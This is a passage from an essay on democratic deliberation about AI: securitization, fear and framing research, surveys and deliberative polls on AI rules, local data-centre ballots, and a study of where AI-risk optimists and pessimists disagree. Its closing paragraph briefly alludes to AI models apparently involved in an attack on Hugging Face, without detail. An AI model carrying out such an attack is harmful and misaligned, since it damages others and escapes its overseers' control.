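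### Survival and emergency powers

Some critics worry about talk of survival even when it is honest and well argued, because people who believe that everyone may die might stop insisting on a debate. The usual theory of how this happens comes from *Security* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. They call the process securitization, and it has these steps:

1. Someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the existence of something people value, such as a nation.
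2. They say the threat justifies measures outside the normal rules of politics, such as secrecy or emergency powers.
3. An audience accepts this. Until it does, the speaker has only tried to securitize the issue.

The theory applies to real threats as well as imaginary ones. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, with one senator voting against it. Six weeks is a short time to debate a large expansion of surveillance. Buzan and his co-authors generally saw securitization as a failure of normal politics because it cuts debate short in this way.

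The people who issued the warnings of September 2026 clearly took the first step. The second is harder to find. Amodei asked for legislation and outside evaluators, and the bill from Sanders and Casar would have to pass Congress like any other. A ban on superintelligence would be drastic, but legislators can still debate it in the ordinary way. The third step had mostly not happened in Washington by the end of that month, since the president called the warnings exaggerated and the labs signed a voluntary accord.

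The theory fits some of the smaller details better. Hinton briefed senators privately, and the evaluators in Amodei's plan would see confidential records. If a few experts with special access decide when a model is too dangerous, everyone else learns the decision but not the reasons for it. A law could reduce this problem by requiring evaluators to publish their findings with only the hazardous details removed.

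Talk of a race with China can also securitize AI. It presents the nation's future as at stake, and Speaker Johnson used it as a reason not to hold an emergency session on regulation. The administration's task force against state AI laws could also take decisions away from state legislatures. Anyone who objects to cutting debate short out of fear of extinction should also object to doing so out of fear of China.

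### Fear and silence

People who warn the public can reply that fear makes citizens pay attention. In *Affective Intelligence and Political Judgment* (2000), the political scientists George Marcus, Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen argued that people usually rely on habits such as party loyalty, and that anxiety interrupts those habits and leads people to look for information.

Later research partly supports this. Bethany Albertson and Shana Kushner Gadarian found in *Anxious Politics* (2015) that anxious people look for more information but are drawn most to threatening information. Anxiety also made people more willing to trust experts and to support policies that promised protection. Consistent with what both sides say about fear, a reader whom Coxon frightened might spend an evening learning about AI, read mostly alarming articles, and become more inclined to leave the matter to specialists.

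Anger may do more harm than anxiety. MacKuen and three colleagues reported in *Civic Engagements* (2010) that anxious people became more willing to hear the other side and to compromise, while angry people became less willing. None of this research was about AI, but if the result carries over, phrases like "gambling with our lives", "cartel" and "doomer cult" could damage a debate more than a frightening forecast does, because they give listeners somebody to be angry with.

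Silence about a danger can also fail the public. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, Soviet officials waited about 36 hours to evacuate the nearest city, and told the rest of the country only after Swedish engineers had detected the radiation. People didn't panic in those first hours, but they couldn't make any decisions about the danger either. Coxon wrote that executives tone down their language for the press. If that is true, voters have been weighing a milder version of what the executives believe. That is a good reason for worried insiders to speak up, though it doesn't excuse them for exaggerating.

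### Talking to people who heard something else

Framing experiments usually test people who read alone. In *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson also tested people who discussed what they had read. Participants read an article that presented a proposal to limit campaign donations either as a matter of free speech or as a way to curb special interests. Some then gave their opinions without discussing the article. Others first discussed it in a group whose members had all read the same version, or in a group whose members had read different versions.

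The frames changed the opinions of people who hadn't talked to anyone and of people who had talked only with readers of the same version. In groups that mixed readers of different versions, the effect disappeared. Even among people who hadn't been in these groups, it was gone about ten days later.

If the same holds for AI, whom people discuss it with matters more than how the arguments are worded. Someone who reads Amodei's essay and discusses it with a colleague who has read Sacks should end up less dependent on either. A group chat in which everybody shares Coxon's post, or everybody mocks it, would not have this effect. However, the result may not apply to two people who have quarrelled about AI online for years, because the participants in the experiment had read their articles only minutes earlier and had no reputation to defend.

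Discussion can also push people apart. Cass Sunstein has found that like-minded groups tend to become more extreme as they talk. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 80 papers on deliberation and polarization. The papers were about evenly split between finding that polarization increased and finding that it decreased.

### Ten arguments about testing AI

*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, describes a survey of 1,202 American adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Respondents were asked to weigh both sides of a proposed AI rule. One proposal would require AI to pass a test, run by the government or a government-approved independent body, before anyone could use it for decisions about loans, jobs,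 medical coverage and similar matters.

Participants read a briefing, then five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternating order. Experts from both sides had reviewed the text. The table gives the scores from the full questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Argument | Found it convincing | Found it very convincing |
|---|---|---|
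| For: companies chasing profit cut corners on safety | 84% | 40% |
| For: errors by AI have already done irreversible harm | 84% | 47% |
| For: government should prevent harm, as it does with drugs | 83% | 39% |
| For: companies use AI to exploit their customers | 82% | 45% |
| For: AI treats some groups worse than others | 77% | 33% |
| Against: federal officials would gain too much power | 69% | 25% |
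| Against: the private sector can move faster | 64% | 22% |
| Against: existing law already makes companies liable | 62% | 20% |
| Against: caution would hurt innovation | 60% | 20% |
| Against: the market will solve the problem | 59% | 19% |

Afterwards, 79% favoured the test and 20% opposed it.

Every argument convinced a majority, so many people must have accepted points from both sides. The argument about officials' power convinced 69% of the sample, and 79% backed the test, so at least 48% did both. Accepting an opponent's point without changing one's conclusion is normal in deliberation. The pattern was clearest among Republicans, who were more worried than Democrats about officials' power (73% against 69%) but also slightly more in favour of the test (84% against 81%).

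Some participants may also have called an argument "somewhat convincing" to be agreeable rather than after thinking about it, so the last column is more informative. The weakest argument for the test strongly convinced more people than the best argument against it did.

The survey can't show how much the arguments changed anyone's mind, because participants gave their opinion of the proposal only after reading all ten, and no comparison group answered without reading them. In March 2024 the programme had found 81% support with the same kind of survey. Participants came from online panels that people choose to join, and the response rate was 7.9%.

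Before participants saw any argument, the briefing framed the issue by comparing the proposed tests with the ones new drugs must pass. Some of the few sentences in the first opposing argument were then needed to deny that AI is like a drug. Comparing AI with other office software would have been just as accurate for many of these programs and might have produced a lower figure.

Extinction had almost no part in this. The briefing mentioned experts who fear uncontrollable AI and others who think that fear exaggerated, but it classed both views as "long term or hypothetical" concerns for later. The result is good evidence that people can weigh arguments about software that decides on loans, but it doesn't show whether they would weigh arguments about human survival as evenly.

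### Deliberative polls

In a survey, people read arguments but don't discuss them with anyone. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes a more demanding method, the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers poll a random, representative sample, send its members balanced briefing materials, bring them together for small-group discussions, let them question experts who disagree with each other, and then poll them again. Average opinions often change substantially, and participants learn a good deal. Opposing parties can also move closer together, mainly on complicated policy questions and less on symbolic ones tied to people's identities.

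In October 2025, Stanford researchers ran one on Colorado's AI law, which regulated algorithms that help make decisions about people and did not cover generative AI. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part. They discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, consumer rights, and what developers and the companies using their systems should be responsible for.

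The organisers compared participants with control groups of 273 Americans and 67 Coloradans. Without these groups, they couldn't tell whether a change in opinion came from deliberation, the news, or answering the same questions twice. Suppose, hypothetically, that support for a rule rises from 60% to 70% among people who deliberate and to 64% among people who don't. Deliberation then accounts for about six of the ten points. The Colorado sample is too small to detect a change of that size, because a percentage based on 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 points.

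Stanford and Meta ran a larger forum in 2023, this one on generative AI, which gives a better idea of how deliberation changes opinions. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,545 participants and 1,108 controls. Goyal and colleagues reanalysed the data to see whether people had reconsidered their views or merely drifted towards the middle together.

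The researchers compared every pair of participants to see whether the one who was more supportive at the start was still more supportive at the end. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that swapped. Suppose three people rate a policy 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. If their final ratings are 4, 5 and 6, they disagree less, but all three pairs keep their order, so tau is 1. If their final ratings are 6, 5 and 7, one pair has swapped, so tau is two-thirds minus one-third, or about 0.33.

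Tau was lower among participants than among controls on 93% of the questions, so deliberation rearranged who agreed with whom, but it did not reliably produce agreement. Participants' opinions converged on some issues and diverged on others, while opinions in the control group converged simply because people answered twice. The controls read no briefing and heard no experts, so the comparison can't separate the effect of discussion from that of information.

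Goyal and colleagues also studied 6,232 statements from a 2021 forum of American students on politics, climate and the economy. Groups moved towards the positions their members voiced, and moved more when speakers backed those positions up. Raising new points had no comparable effect. These results may not show that careful reasoning persuades people, because the study counted examples and anecdotes as backing, so a vivid story could score as well as careful evidence. The study was also observational, and groups that were already changing their minds may have attracted better-argued statements.

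*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much group discussion changes people's positions. In its control group, positions moved by an average of 0.24 points on a seven-point scale before the discussion and 0.70 points during it.

### Who writes the briefing, and who has to listen

Someone has to choose what participants in these forums discuss and read. In November 2025, Stanford held a forum on AI agents for 503 people in the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as taking part. Academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing for balance. Participants liked agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of them in medicine and finance, but were open to those uses if, for example, the agent had to ask for approval before completing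 an action.

Those are sensible preferences, and there is no sign that the companies steered anyone towards them. But the forum asked how companies should develop and deploy agents, so a person who thinks companies shouldn't build more capable agents at all, or should first pay for the damage existing ones have done, would have had trouble giving that answer. Outside reviewers can correct a slanted briefing more easily than they can correct a narrow agenda.

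Companies have several reasons to pay for this kind of exercise. Malkin and Alnemr's *Big tech driven deliberative projects* examines ones that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Alice Siu (2025), who helps run the Stanford forums, complains that a small group of people decides how AI behaves "behind closed doors". Inviting 503 members of the public is an improvement on that, but the companies can ignore what they hear and still say that they consulted the public.

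Legislators can also ignore public deliberation. In 2026 Colorado repealed and replaced the law that the Stanford participants had discussed, according to FPF, a privacy think tank. The old law would have made companies assess in advance the risk that their AI would discriminate. It was due to take effect the month after the governor signed its replacement. A news report carried by ArcaMax called the change a "weakening", but the sponsor said the new law gave consumers meaningful protection without hampering developers. He may be right, but the participants had no power over the outcome.

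Officials are more likely to listen when they have asked the question themselves. Snohomish County in Washington State invited 40 randomly selected residents to spend three weekends considering how the county government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a Swiss assembly of 40 citizens that produced 20 proposals. Forty people can examine a question thoroughly, but they can't represent every view in a county or a country, and people who can spare three weekends may differ from the rest of the population.

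### Data centres on the ballot

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast. Few of them can affect the speed of research, but some have been able to vote on a data center near their homes.

Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* that the side favouring limits won all but one of the 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November 2026. Voters passed 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month pauses. They defeated 13 that would have helped data centres or expressed support for them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal for extra review of certain developments.

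Many of these questions were specific enough for voters to weigh without first settling whether AI will kill everyone. In Grove City, Ohio, residents decided that a development needs voters' approval if it covers more than 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or uses more than half a million gallons of water a day. Perry, Ohio, now requires developers of the largest data centres to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax breaks.

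The reasons people gave were mostly local too. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions energy bills, land use and the economic effects of AI. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) quotes Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, who heard about utility bills and data centres at almost every door. In June, 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a ban on data centres whose stated aims were to protect air, water, health and utility rates, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

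These reports can't rule out other motives, because ballots don't record voters' reasons. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) points out that competing descriptions of AI can become politically important by creating coalitions. A resident worried about her electricity bill and a neighbour worried about extinction can vote for the same ban. So can someone like Karpf, who wants to slow the industry but considers the extinction story overblown.

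The votes did well on inclusion, which is one standard for judging deliberation. Every registered voter in the town could take part, and Mahoney reports that citizens, not officials, started more than half of the measures. But a vote counts preferences, and voters didn't have to hear the other side first. The towns also weren't a random sample, because a question usually reaches the ballot where people already feel strongly about it.

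People outside the town had no vote, although the decision can affect them, because a company that can't build in one place may build in another. Mahoney notes that data centres are already more likely to be in communities of colour, so bans in well-organised towns could send more data centres to places with less power to refuse. A state or national rule could deal with that, but it would bring back the arguments about who should write it.

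### Facts, values or trust

How much a discussion can achieve depends on what people disagree about. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to identify these disagreements by mapping the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, a series of long interviews, many of them with AI researchers. They used 493 episodes released from April 2018 to March 2026.

Language models broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, then sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, definitions and judgements of value. They also filled in premises a guest had left unstated. Next they paired optimists with pessimists, looked for premises that couldn't both be true, and picked out the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the others were settled. The table shows how common each type of premise was behind the root disagreements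 and, in brackets, in the arguments overall.

| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Causes: what leads to what | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) |
| Forecasts: what will happen | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) |
| Facts: what is true now | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) |
| Values: what is good or bad | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) |

Optimists and pessimists about extinction mostly agree on the present facts and want similar things. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks well-behaved AI systems can contain the bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and thinks the first serious failure could be the last. Evidence can bear on both disagreements, and some appeared in July 2026, after the last of these interviews.

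In arguments about AI companions, by contrast, guests disagreed over what counts as a real relationship, a question that better data on loneliness wouldn't settle. They also contradicted one another less often than they seemed to. Only 26% of the opposing pairs on companions had incompatible conclusions, compared with 82% on existential risk.

The result for extinction is encouraging, and human reviewers who checked a sample of the extracted arguments found none that were invented. But podcast guests aren't the public, and an interviewer who likes technical questions will hear a lot about mechanisms. People who agree that extinction is bad, and even share a forecast, can also still disagree about other questions of value, such as how much risk to accept for earlier cures, or whether a few powerful companies are worse than many dangerous models.

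Evidence may not bring even the experts to agree. Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project in which people on opposite sides of the extinction question discussed their differences for months and hardly converged. That project also traced the dispute to disagreements about forecasts and causes. Koçak and colleagues think mapping the disagreement is more useful to undecided onlookers than to the experts. They also worry that a dispute about forecasts could become one about identity, which would be harder to resolve. The slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" frames the dispute as one about identity.

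Their method has no category for trust, although much of the dispute in September 2026 was about whom to believe. In the Maryland survey, the most convincing argument against testing AI was about the power of federal officials, and an argument about companies' greed tied for the most convincing in favour. Distrust can also look like a belief about causes. Someone who says a licensing agency would protect large companies may say so because they don't trust the people who would run the agency.

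One way to separate the two is to give people who distrust each other the same evidence. Sacks and Karpf could each name a technical expert, and OpenAI could let both read its full records of the attack on Hugging Face. If the experts agreed about what the models had done, much of the earlier dispute was probably about trust. If they still disagreed about what more capable models would do, their disagreement would be about a forecast, and each could write down in advance what they expected to see.
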